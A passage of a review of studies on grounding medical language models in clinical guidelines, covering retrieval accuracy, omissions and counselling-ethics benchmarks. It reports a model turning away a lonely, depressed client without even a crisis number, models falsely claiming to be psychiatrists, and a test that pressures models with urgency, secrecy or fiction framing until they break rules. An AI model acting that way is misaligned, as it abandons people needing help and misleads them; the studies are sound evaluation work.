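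Still, failed blinding does not prove that the ratings were wrong. The surgeons graded against a reference answer from the guideline, and a reply that matched it closely probably did come from a model with the guideline in its prompt. If retrieval improves answers a great deal, graders will recognize those answers by their quality even with the citations removed, so full blinding may be impossible in this kind of experiment.

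Vollmer and colleagues therefore put the most weight on measures that a program can compute from the search logs, because surgeons' expectations cannot affect them. The search returned the needed section among its first five passages for 92% of questions. The other measure, which they call groundedness, checks whether citations point to passages in the model's prompt. It rose from 0% without the guideline to between 51% and 89% with it, depending on the model.

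They also prove less than their place in the ranking suggests. A model without passages cannot cite one, so the 0% was certain before the experiment began. Even with passages, a reply can cite the correct section and misstate it. The logs show that the search worked and that a reader could check many of the answers, but not whether the answers were better. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that groundedness does not independently prove greater accuracy.

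The evidence for better answers thus comes mostly from the judge. Its scores correlated well with the surgeons' (0.81), but the surgeons could tell which answers were grounded despite the blinding, and the judge might have too, so their agreement does not show that the judge was unbiased. Vollmer and colleagues could test one common worry, that LLM judges prefer long answers. The grounded answers were much shorter, averaging 264 words against 484, and adjusting for length still left a gain of 0.48 points. The hallucination check depends less on taste than a five-point scale does, because it tests whether a reply contradicts a reference answer or makes something up. Bias alone is unlikely to explain a drop in hallucinations as large as the one in the table, in all five models.

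### When the correct passage is certain to be there

To separate search errors from other errors, Vollmer and colleagues also tested an oracle condition, in which they gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly. Its accuracy score was 4.08 without the guideline, 4.44 with ordinary retrieval and 4.96 with the correct section, where the judge found no hallucinations. Ordinary retrieval thus raised the score by 0.36 points, compared with 0.88 for the correct section.

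Failed searches can't account for all of the remaining 0.52. If 92% recall means the search missed the needed section for four of the 50 questions, and each miss lost the maximum of four points, the average would fall by only 0.32. Some of the loss must then have come from questions where the right section was in the prompt, perhaps because the other four passages distracted the model or because a full answer needed more than one section. Vollmer and colleagues traced errors to both the search and the writing of the answer. The oracle result comes from a single model, but it shows that near-perfect answers to these questions were possible.

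Vollmer and colleagues' figures on difficulty are weaker evidence because they come only from the first round, which used different models and had ineffective blinding. Questions were rated as harder if they were clinically complex or if a complete answer needed several sections of the guideline. On easy questions, the GPT-5 system with the guideline scored 4.46, about 1.8 points above the average of the four models without it. On hard ones it scored 3.54, and its lead shrank to about 0.85. The models without the guideline did about equally badly at every level, so the lead shrank because the GPT-5 system did worse on harder questions. This would be expected if its search often found one of the necessary sections and missed another. The reasoning may also have been harder, and only nine of the questions were easy.

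### Faithfulness and safety in the NICE system

Lewis and colleagues built a system to search a much larger collection, England's NICE guidelines. On 7,901 test questions, it returned the right passage among the first five results 98.2% of the time and among the first ten 99.1% of the time. Keyword search alone returned it among the first ten 88.7% of the time.

Lewis and colleagues then put 70 questions to several models with and without retrieval, and had an LLM judge score faithfulness, meaning how well the source text supports the claims in an answer. OpenAI's o4-mini improved the most, from 34.8% to 99.5%, and this gain of 64.7 points is the paper's headline figure. GPT-4.1 went from 59.6% to 99.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.9% to 99.1%. Sonnet scored 88.3% with a web search restricted to NICE's site, so nearly three quarters of its improvement came with plain access to the website.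 The purpose-built search and its stricter prompt added the rest.

Faithfulness measures agreement with a source, so it is an awkward way to compare answers given with and without that source. A model without the source loses marks for true statements the source doesn't contain, while a model with the source keeps full marks if it accurately repeats half of a recommendation and omits the rest.

Seven NHS clinicians noticed the second problem when they graded the answers of o4-mini and GPT-4.1, both with retrieval, to the same 70 questions. On average, each clinician judged three of o4-mini's answers unsafe and one of GPT-4.1's. Most of these answers were incomplete but contained nothing false. Some, for example, lacked the full criteria for cancer screening. Yet o4-mini had the highest faithfulness score in the test, 0.2 points above GPT-4.1's. Lewis and colleagues attributed the discrepancy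 to the automated measures, none of which checked for completeness.

GPT-4.1 gave one unsafe answer and o4-mini gave three. Lewis and colleagues correctly present this 67% reduction as a comparison between the two models. Both models had retrieval, so the figure does not measure the effect of retrieval. But *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), a paper on a diagnostic system made of several AI agents, cites it among the gains from retrieval, next to the 99.5% for faithfulness, which was o4-mini's score. No clinician in Lewis and colleagues' study graded an answer written without retrieval, so the effect of retrieval on safety remains unknown.

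### Stroke guidelines, prostate tests and the early studies

*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) used two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck. It tested four models with retrieval but only one, GPT-4o-mini, without it. Two specialists rated the answers to 85 questions as correct, inaccurate or wrong. With retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's correct answers rose from 20.0% to 57.6% and its wrong ones fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The best model with retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 70.6% correctly. These models are old now, and one of the two specialists had helped to write the questions.

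One of the researchers reviewed the four grounded models' 50 wrong answers and attributed 40 to the search, eight to the model's reasoning and two to the wording of the question. Some retrieved passages described a similar but different procedure, and the software had made some tables unreadable when it split up the document. In a separate test, the embedding model they had used put the right passage among the first five for only 74.7% of questions, compared with 82.0% for BM25 keyword scoring. Vector search had easily beaten BM25 in the NICE tests, so a developer can't assume that a method that worked for one collection will suit another in a different language.

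Tung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, wrote 44 fictional cases about a blood test for prostate cancer. Five junior clinicians made a recommendation for each case, first from memory and then with any reference material they liked. They followed the guidelines in 62.3% of cases from memory and in 74.1% with the material. A system with access to the European and American urology guidelines followed them in 95.5% of cases.

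This study compared a product with people, and it can't isolate the effect of retrieval because no model answered without the guidelines. Other parts of the system may also have helped. Before the language model made a recommendation, a separate module estimated the patient's life expectancy and stopped the case if the patient was unlikely to live ten years or was over 72, so fixed code made some of the decisions about when to withhold the test. The clinicians spent an average of 28 seconds on each case when they could consult references, only five seconds longer than when they worked from memory. The European guideline alone has 239 pages, so they can't have read much of it.

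The system's 95.5% is also less precise than it sounds. The system answered 210 of 220 correctly, but the 220 were five runs of the same 44 cases, and it got the same two cases wrong every time. In one, the life-expectancy module ruled out the test for a 72-year-old man with strong risk factors. In the other, a 55-year-old man had a reading of 2.8. The search had found a passage that put the usual threshold at 3.0 and advised repeating the test for a "moderately elevated" result. Although both statements were in the prompt, the model failed to combine them and recommended a needless repeat.

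Earlier studies reported some of the largest gains. According to Lewis and colleagues, Ferber and colleagues (2024) raised GPT-4's correct answers on cancer guidelines from 57% to 84%, and Kresevic and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy on hepatitis C guidelines from 43% to 99%. These results helped establish retrieval in medicine, but the models tested are now several generations old. Kresevic and colleagues also reformatted the guideline for the model, so their gain reflects both retrieval and careful editing.

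The average effect across biomedicine looks smaller. Vollmer and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright, who found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). That would take a model from 60% correct to about 67%. In the neurovascular study, retrieval multiplied GPT-4o-mini's odds of a correct answer by more than five. The questions may explain part of the difference. The answer to a biomedical question can appear in thousands of papers in the model's training data, while the exact wording of a German stroke guideline is found mainly in the guideline itself.

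### What the reviews found

In *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies on Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment and concluded that retrieval improved usability without improving accuracy. This seems to contradict the findings above, but it is based on a single study in which 20 caregivers tried two chatbots and filled in a usability questionnaire. The chatbot with retrieval scored 83.8 and the other 72.5. However, the one with retrieval ran on GPT-4 and also had a knowledge graph, while the other was the older ChatGPT-3.5, so the gain in usability may have little to do with retrieval. The review gives no accuracy figures for either chatbot, so it seems to offer no evidence either way on whether retrieval affects accuracy.

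A broader review found that such gaps are common. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), by a team at Capital Medical University in Beijing, covers 157 studies of retrieval in health care published between January 2024 and May 2026. Only 47 tested the search separately from the final answer. In the other 110, a reader cannot tell whether a poor result came from the search or the model, or whether a good one came from retrieval or a better prompt. Only 45 of the 157 studies formally assessed safety.

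The grading was often weak as well. Of the 94 studies with human graders, 26 reported how well the graders agreed, and of the 41 with an LLM judge, 15 reported any measure against bias. The oral cancer experiment is unusually thorough by these standards, because it tested whether its blinding had worked and reported that it had not. Many of the other studies may have had the same problem, since grounded answers tend to cite their sources, which can help graders identify them.

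The review also found that 140 of the 157 studies were done entirely offline, with no test in a real or realistic workflow. Trials with practitioners form a small, separate literature.

### Questions written from the guideline

In most of these experiments, someone picked a recommendation from the guideline and wrote a question that it answers. Lewis and colleagues automated this for their search test by having a small language model write a question that each passage would answer. Vach and colleagues did the same. Such questions favor a system that has the guideline, because they are likely to share the passage's vocabulary and the collection is certain to contain an answer.

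The grading has the same bias, because the reference answers come from the guideline. A model that replies with the American recommendation, or with the result of a trial published after March 2021, loses marks on the German oral cancer questions. This is the right way to mark for a hospital that wants its staff to follow the German guideline, but a higher score shows closer agreement with one document, which is not always better medicine. In the first round of the oral cancer study, the systems differed most on the questions about recommendation strength and grades of evidence, which a model can hardly answer without the document. A test with more of these questions will show a larger benefit from providing the guideline.

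People who need help don't base their questions on the guideline. Lewis and colleagues found that when the NICE system ranked the right passage poorly, the question was usually too vague, and they did not regard this as a failure of the search. But a tired volunteer or a worried patient will type vague questions. Someone writing a test question from the helpline's rule on suicide would naturally mention suicide, which the texter in the example never did. Lewis and colleagues also did not test whether the system declines to answer when no guideline covers the question, and such cases can't arise if every question comes from a guideline.

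Chen, Cui and Cao (2026) avoided this advantage in *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support*. They attached 305 eye-care guidelines to a model but took their questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians. They selected 78 prompts by keyword. The system could decide whether to consult the guidelines, and it discarded pages that seemed irrelevant. It scored 0.552 overall, and GPT-5.2 without the system scored 0.556. Their accuracy was also nearly the same, at 0.627 and 0.632 respectively.

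The grounded system scored higher on the 16 prompts from HealthBench's hard subset, 0.386 against 0.297, but 16 prompts are too few to rely on. On a related OpenAI test, a change that Cruz and Rey-Blanco made to their system gained 3.4 points on 50 cases but lost 2.5 on the full set of 525. Guidelines may well help most on the hard eye-care prompts, which tend to depend on exact thresholds and contraindications, but testing this would take a few hundred such prompts. The null result also has weaknesses. The keywords included "eye" and "vision", which can appear in conversations that have little to do with eye disease, and a guideline can't improve an answer to a question it doesn't cover.

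Even so, it makes a large general benefit for strong models look unlikely on questions the guideline doesn't cover. Cruz and Rey-Blanco judged that missing knowledge caused most of their system's complete failures, but they expected guideline retrieval to add only 3 to 5 points. Retrieval may also make answers worse. Medical experts who graded one system stage by stage found its answers less factual with retrieval than without. The eye-care system gave less complete answers than GPT-5.2 alone, scoring 0.461 against 0.501 for completeness on all 78 prompts and 0.048 against 0.097 on the hard ones. Chen, Cui and Cao suspect that their system uses its evidence too cautiously. When they removed the step that rewrites each question into search terms, completeness rose to 0.551, higher than GPT-5.2's, but communication quality fell.

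## Where grounded answers go wrong

A grounded answer can fail because the search missed the right passage, or because the model overlooked or misused it. To find out which, someone has to read the retrieved passages alongside the answer, which is slow and expensive.

### Following a fact from the search to the answer

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts evaluate how GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half of the questions came from patients on an online consultation service, and half from practice material for the American medical licensing examination. The experts made 80,482 separate judgments about the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

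They judged everything against "must-have statements", single facts that an adequate answer has to contain. For the helpline's texter, one would be that the reply must ask about suicide. Physicians had already marked the must-have statements for the patients' questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o picked them out of explanations written by experts, and a medical student who checked a sample agreed with 81% of its choices. The 200 questions had 1,924 must-have statements, nearly ten each.

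The search returned 16 passages per question, but only 21.8% of them supported even one must-have statement, fully or in part. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages on Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama used some of this in its answer.

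GPT-4o and Llama then made poor use of the retrieved passages. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages in its prompt, and Llama only 27.4%. About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage, and when the researchers looked up a sample of these, they could not confirm the existence of 77% of them.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. One false statement fails a whole answer on this measure, and the share of individual statements that were factual fell by less than two points for each model. The size of the decline is uncertain, because GPT-4o's drop was a net 12 answers out of 200 and the graders agreed only moderately about what was factual (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the graders found no sign of the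 improvement that retrieval is supposed to bring.

Based on the experts' judgments, the table gives the share of must-have statements that the answers contained, grouped by what had happened to the evidence for each statement.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without and with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7%, 66.8% | 51.9%, 57.1% |
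| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2%, 58.8% | 52.0%, 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1%, 56.4% | 46.7%, 39.4% |

Completeness rose only when the search found the evidence and the model cited it. The bottom row is the most informative because it compares the same model on the same facts, and the only change is the addition of passages that lack those facts to the prompt. Llama supplied 46.7% of the facts from memory without the passages and 39.4% with them. This is the case where b falls below b₀ in the formula for the on-guideline rate. The search missed nearly 60% of the needed facts, so these losses outweighed the gains elsewhere.

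The other two rows are harder to interpret. When a model includes a fact in its answer, it often cites a passage for it, so the citation may only be a sign that the fact was included. Telling a model to cite more would not necessarily make its answers more complete.

Both models' statements were less often factual when they cited irrelevant passages. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.3% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The study was real and had used that dose, but it had not examined whether the dose was safe.

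### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weaknesses. To improve the search, they had the model answer the question from memory and used its reasoning as the search query instead of the user's words. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments and used it to filter the results. If the filter removed every passage, the model answered without retrieved text.

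The paper has been revised since it was first posted in November 2025 and now covers nine models, some of them recent. The table shows accuracy on 2,374 exam-style questions that were not used to design the repair.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval | Repaired compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% | +2.6 |
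| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | −1.0 |

Repaired retrieval beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models, but ordinary retrieval had made six of them worse. Compared with no retrieval, the gain from repaired retrieval mostly shrank as the models got stronger, and the two strongest gained nothing. On 1,278 clinical cases published by the JAMA journals, ordinary retrieval cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the repair brought it back to 84.4%. The remaining one-point loss could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −2.3 to +0.3).

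Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what common medical sources contain, so retrieved passages add little, while a misleading one can still cause a wrong answer. Their tests contained hardly any of the material that most justifies retrieval, such as newly revised guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records, so they don't conclude that retrieval is useless for strong models.

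Many errors remained after the repair. In 27 of the JAMA cases, experts found that the passages covered only 41.1% of must-have statements, up from 33.6%, and that 36.3% of the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited were still irrelevant. Searching with the model's own reasoning works only if that reasoning starts out correct. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, but the model first suspected parvovirus, so the search returned evidence about parvovirus and none about ehrlichiosis.

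The helpline's texter would probably have the same problem. If the model's first draft is about bedtimes and coffee, a search based on that draft will return the sleep tips again. If the draft already asked about suicide, the search would easily find the rule, but the rule would add little.

### One guideline or a whole library

These results seem to contradict the oral cancer experiment, in which all five models scored higher with the guideline. Much of the difference probably comes from what was searched. Kim and colleagues searched 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, a set of textbooks, a clinical reference work and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. The guideline passages made up little more than 1% of the collection. Vollmer and colleagues searched a single guideline that was certain to contain the answer.

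The questions differed too. Patients' questions and licensing exams cover general medicine, which models can answer from training much better than they can answer questions about one German guideline. The choice of models could have shifted the results in either direction, because a weaker model benefits more from a good passage but is also more easily distracted by a bad one.

Even a cleaned-up collection has to fit the questions. When Kim and colleagues limited the repaired search to textbooks, guidelines and the clinical reference work, accuracy on the JAMA cases was lower than without retrieval. Those cases require the most likely diagnosis or the best next step for an unusual patient, whom a guideline may not discuss.

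In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, tested a collection that did fit. They used a model to write 3,200 patient scenarios from 354 monographs (articles on single conditions) in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. They then measured how often a model's plan for the patient followed the monograph.

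| What the model received | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 83.1% | 71.6% |
| Up to five monographs that it chose by title | 88.9% | 73.2% |
| The right monograph | 92.4% | 77.5% |
| The right excerpt | 96.2% | 86.1% |

Here a strong, recent model clearly gained from retrieval, while the weaker model gained only 1.6 points from monographs it chose itself. This reverses the pattern that Kim and colleagues found. The weaker model needed the information more, and it gained 14.5 points when given the right excerpt, but it was much worse at finding the relevant lines in a long document. A small model may therefore benefit more from a well-trimmed excerpt than from a better search.

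The figures for excerpts overstate performance because the excerpts were structured summaries of the monographs, and the scenarios and marking criteria came from those same summaries. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, although the grader's ratings matched physicians' ratings on 89% of 200 plans.

The search was again least accurate when the problem was still unclear. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right monograph for 97.3% of the scenarios about treatment, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but for 56.1% of those that asked what the patient might have. The monographs are titled by condition, and neither undiagnosed patients nor people who contact a helpline come with the name of a condition to search for.

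### Errors with the right passage in the prompt

Even when given the right monograph, Gemini 3.8 Flash departed from the guidance in 7.6% of its answers, and when given the right excerpt, in 3.8%. Bergamaschi and colleagues used a model to sort these errors and no clinician checked the result, so the categories are rough. In about half of the errors, the model left out a main treatment or test, or a secondary check. In the rest, it postponed something that should be done at once under the guidance, or applied a rule meant for a different group of patients.

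One scenario described a patient with a trapped nerve in the lower back and weakness in the foot, for whom the guidance called for an immediate MRI scan. The model ordered the scan in most runs when given the excerpt, but usually delayed it when given the full monograph, because it applied the monograph's rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. That rule was correct for other patients.

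The model made a different kind of error when it received only excerpts. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula, it received the section on investigations and ordered every scan and examination listed there. It left out the antibiotics, which appeared only in the section on treatment. A developer who cuts a handbook into short passages risks the same error.

Guidance for conversations may be harder still to apply. Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-RAG*, tested models on written exposure therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress with a detailed manual. They wrote 33 questions, of which 18 were multiple choice, ten were yes-or-no and five were open-ended. Each model answered every question under three conditions:

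- with three passages that supported the right answer
- with the same passages mixed among misleading ones
- with plausible passages that did not contain the answer

Of the 18 models in the results, 13 answered every multiple-choice question correctly, but none answered every yes-or-no question correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did best on the yes-or-no questions, with 10% wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 got 20% wrong, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30% wrong.

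Potluri and colleagues report that errors persisted even with the right passages, but they don't break accuracy down by condition, so the error rate in that condition is unknown. There were ten yes-or-no questions, so each mistake lowers the score by ten percentage points. One model scored 0% on them, although guessing would get about half right. The scoring required an exact match, so that model may have answered in the wrong format.

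Comments from two clinicians, a psychologist certified in the therapy and a psychiatrist, are more useful than the scores. The clinicians found that the models' mistakes clustered in grey areas of the manual. For example, many models said that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically give no specific feedback at that point, but they may mention how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible, which a yes-or-no answer can't express. The clinicians thought a model might well fail such a question and still respond properly in a session, so the test gives only weak evidence that models break the protocol.

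### Recognising a recommendation and acting on it

Some failures to follow guidance have nothing to do with retrieval, because a model can recognise a recommendation on the page and still not think of it when a patient needs it. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) built CPGBench to test this difference in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each one, they had DeepSeek-R1 write a conversation between a patient and a clinician who applies the recommendation.

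In the detection task, a model read the whole conversation, picked out any clinical recommendations and named the guidelines they came from. In the adherence task, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the model wrote the next reply. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply contained the recommendation. The eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but put only 21.8% to 63.2% of them into their replies. GPT-5 had the highest adherence.

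The gap between detecting recommendations and applying them was wider for the 6,632 that a model had classed as safety-critical, meaning omitting or delaying them could lead to death or severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 detected 86.9% of these and applied 61.3%. Llama3-8B detected 82.6% and applied 16.7%.

The detection task doesn't really test knowledge, although Tan and colleagues describe the gap as one between knowing and doing. The recommendation is already in the conversation, so a careful reader could pick it out without having seen the guideline. Naming the guideline is closer to a test of knowledge, and the best model, GPT-5, managed it 29.7% of the time. Adherence may also look worse than it is, because the model under test writes only one reply in a multi-turn conversation and fails if it sensibly asks another question before giving advice.

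Medically trained reviewers checked a sample of the replies and rated about 44% as containing part of the recommendation. GPT-4o could only pass or fail a reply, and the reviewers judged more than half of those it failed to be partly right. Such incomplete advice is less alarming than wrong advice but harder for a patient to notice.

None of the eight models had retrieval or any guideline text, so CPGBench measures b₀, the rate without documents. A low b₀ means retrieval could help a lot, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much it would.

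### Answers that leave things out

A system can leave things out even when it only copies from the document. Ive and colleagues had models select text from hospital guidelines without rewriting it. In their line-selection method, the model received the guideline with numbered lines and returned only line numbers, and a program printed those lines, so the answer couldn't contain an invented sentence. In a second method, called Safety, the model copied out the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and labelled those that were critical to safety.

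Three clinicians compared the answers to 96 questions about acute care with the original guidelines.

| Clinicians' rating | Line selection | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The method designed for safety left out something important in one answer in six. When asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, it gave the core treatment but omitted the drug that protects the stomach and the follow-up with a cardiologist. The likely cause is that its prompt asked for brief answers. The line-selection prompt instead told the model to choose as many relevant lines as possible and to include a line when in doubt, and its answers were more than twice as long, so the experiment doesn't show that numbering the lines prevents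 omissions. Developers who ask for short answers should expect to lose content, even if they explicitly tell the model to keep whatever matters for safety.

The study found no major omissions in 96 answers, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study also included no answers that a model wrote in its own words from the guideline, so it can't show that copying leaves out less than rewriting does.

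Line selection lost its advantage on longer documents. With full NICE guidelines, it recovered 85% to 94% of the medical terms in the reference answers, while another method recovered 95% to 97%. In that method, one model drafts an answer from memory and another copies out the guideline sentences that support, correct or add to it. This resembles the repaired search of Kim and colleagues and should have the same weakness when the draft addresses the wrong problem.

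Every method in the study also began by choosing a single guideline. This works on a ward, where a question usually concerns one diagnosis, but on the helpline, a system that first chose the chapter on sleep would never retrieve the rule about suicide.

### The whole guideline or a few passages

A developer can avoid search errors by putting the entire guideline in the prompt. In *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues compared this with retrieval for a Canadian guideline on concussion in children. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions using the whole guideline, the three recommendations a search ranked highest, or the top five. The researchers measured the share of needed recommendations that it cited (recall) and the share of cited recommendations that were needed (precision).

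| Guidance in the prompt | Recall | Precision | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guideline | 100% | 100% | 45 seconds |
| Top three recommendations | 36.0% | 100% | 25 seconds |
| Top five recommendations | 47.3% | 78.9% | 25 seconds |

The low recall comes largely from the limit on how many recommendations were put in the prompt. With three in the prompt, every recommendation the model cited was needed. If it cited all three, the recall of 0.36 implies that a typical question needed about eight (3 ÷ 0.36 = 8.3). The result with five fits this estimate, because 78.9% of five is about 3.9, which gives a recall of 0.47 (3.9 ÷ 8.3). By this estimate, even a perfect search that returned five recommendations would have reached a recall of only about 60%. A developer should find out how many recommendations a typical answer needs before deciding how many to supply.

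The perfect score for the system with the whole guideline warrants some caution. The researchers built the reference list of recommendations for each question from those an earlier version of the chatbot had cited, removing the ones a clinician had marked as inapplicable and adding the ones marked as missing. If the earlier chatbot worked much like the system with the whole guideline, the list favours that system. Issaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the list may partly reflect the old answers, and they present the study as a pilot on one guideline with an untuned search.

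Models can also do worse with a whole document than with the right excerpt. In tests by Bergamaschi and colleagues, this was true of all seven models, and the extra text hurt the weaker models most. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to nine monographs instead of three, it found the right one more often, but its advice barely improved because the additional monographs were mostly about other conditions.

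When the handbook is short and the model is strong, giving the model the whole document is probably safer. If the delay were like that in the concussion study, each draft would take about 20 seconds longer.

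## Codes of ethics, treatment manuals and model answers

Most of the tests so far measured whether a model's advice was correct. Codes of ethics and treatment manuals also govern conduct, such as whether to give an opinion or ask a question. Most research on conduct comes from counselling.

### Conduct without the code

Researchers cannot tell whether a document improves a model's conduct unless they know how the model behaves without it. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) described that behaviour in detail in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. For 18 months they observed seven trained peer counsellors from an online support service, who were writing prompts for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps a client examine unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors tried the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions, with models such as GPT-4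 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and met weekly to discuss the results. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model wrote the counsellor's next reply at various points in real, anonymised conversations.

The researchers identified 15 kinds of violation, matched them to professional standards such as those of the American Psychological Association (APA), and sorted them into five groups:

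- failing to adapt to the client, for example by ignoring the client's culture
- collaborating poorly, which includes lecturing, imposing solutions and endorsing harmful beliefs
- feigning empathy with phrases such as "I see you"
- discriminating by gender, culture or religion
- handling crises badly, for example by failing to refer the client to somebody qualified

In one simulated session, a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed. The model replied that it was unable to help and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. One of the psychologists called this unethical because it rejected a client who had already described being rejected, and did not even give a crisis line number. The model had arguably followed the standard that tells counsellors to stay within their competence, but it left a distressed person without support.

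The prompts contained CBT techniques, but the paper mentions no code of ethics in them, so the models had something like a treatment manual without the code that would normally accompany it. One of the 15 violations came from following the technique too closely. The models applied stock exercises to everybody and repeatedly classified different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. A longer manual might not fix this and could make it worse.

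The study is qualitative, so it shows what kinds of violation occur but not how often. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) measured rates. Its team extracted 392 principles from five Australian codes and policy documents for psychologists and psychiatrists. Two language models used these principles to write most of the 1,377 multiple-choice questions about the rules and all 2,612 open-ended requests, which were written as if from patients, practitioners or relatives.

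A third model graded the open-ended replies. A reply counted as ethical if it met a minimum quality standard and avoided eight kinds of violation: conflicts of interest, false credentials, breaches of confidentiality, misinformation, disrespect, acting beyond one's competence, other misconduct, and applying another country's rules. Across 14 models, the share of ethical replies ranged from 9.7% to 84.8%. The models did not receive the principles, only an instruction to answer "in the context of Australia".

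The models that scored highest on knowledge of the rules did not always give the most ethical replies. Meditron3-14B, a medical model, had the highest score on the multiple-choice questions, at 81.0%, but only 69.1% of its open-ended replies were ethical. Its developers built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose model that scored 75.3% on the questions and gave ethical open-ended replies 84.8% of the time. All 14 models were small by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

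A retrieved document should help more with some of these violations than with others. Many models referred Australians to American services, and one gave the number of an American suicide line. A page with the local number would supply the missing fact. Other models claimed to be psychiatrists. They presumably already had enough information to avoid this error, so a page stating that a chatbot is not a psychiatrist would have to work by restricting their answers.

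### Conduct under pressure

Testing a single reply can miss violations that occur only when a client insists. For *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 1,058 Chinese-language scenarios from 106 principles in Chinese law and professional guidance. Each began with a request that would tempt a counsellor to break a rule. If the model's first reply was acceptable, a simulated user kept pressing for up to 14 more turns, for example by claiming urgency, offering secrecy or recasting the request as fiction. Before each turn, a program tried up to 20 continuations and chose an approach that seemed likely to succeed. The conversation ended at the first violation.

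The last column of the table is calculated from the first-reply violation rate p as 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵. This is the share of conversations that would contain at least one violation if each of the 15 replies failed independently with probability p.

| Model | Violation in the first reply | Violation within 15 replies | Expected if replies failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% | 69% |
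| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 71.6% | 99% |
| ChatCounselor (trained for counselling) | 66.7% | 94.1% | over 99% |

Every model kept to the rules better over whole conversations than would be expected if turns were independent, even though the researchers had designed the later turns to be harder. Failures therefore seem to cluster. Models fail some scenarios immediately, and a model that has followed the rules for a few turns may tend to keep following them. The assumption of independent turns, which gave bleak results for the helpline example, was probably too pessimistic. But a first reply is still a poor guide to the whole conversation, since about three quarters of the conversations in which GPT-5.5 broke a rule began with an acceptable reply.

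Ordinary clients don't search for the most effective way to make a counsellor act unethically. When the simulated user chose the type of pressure at random instead, Qwen3-32B's violation rate fell from about 56% to 31%. The grading was also imperfect, as the judge agreed with human experts on 87% of a sample of 100 conversations.

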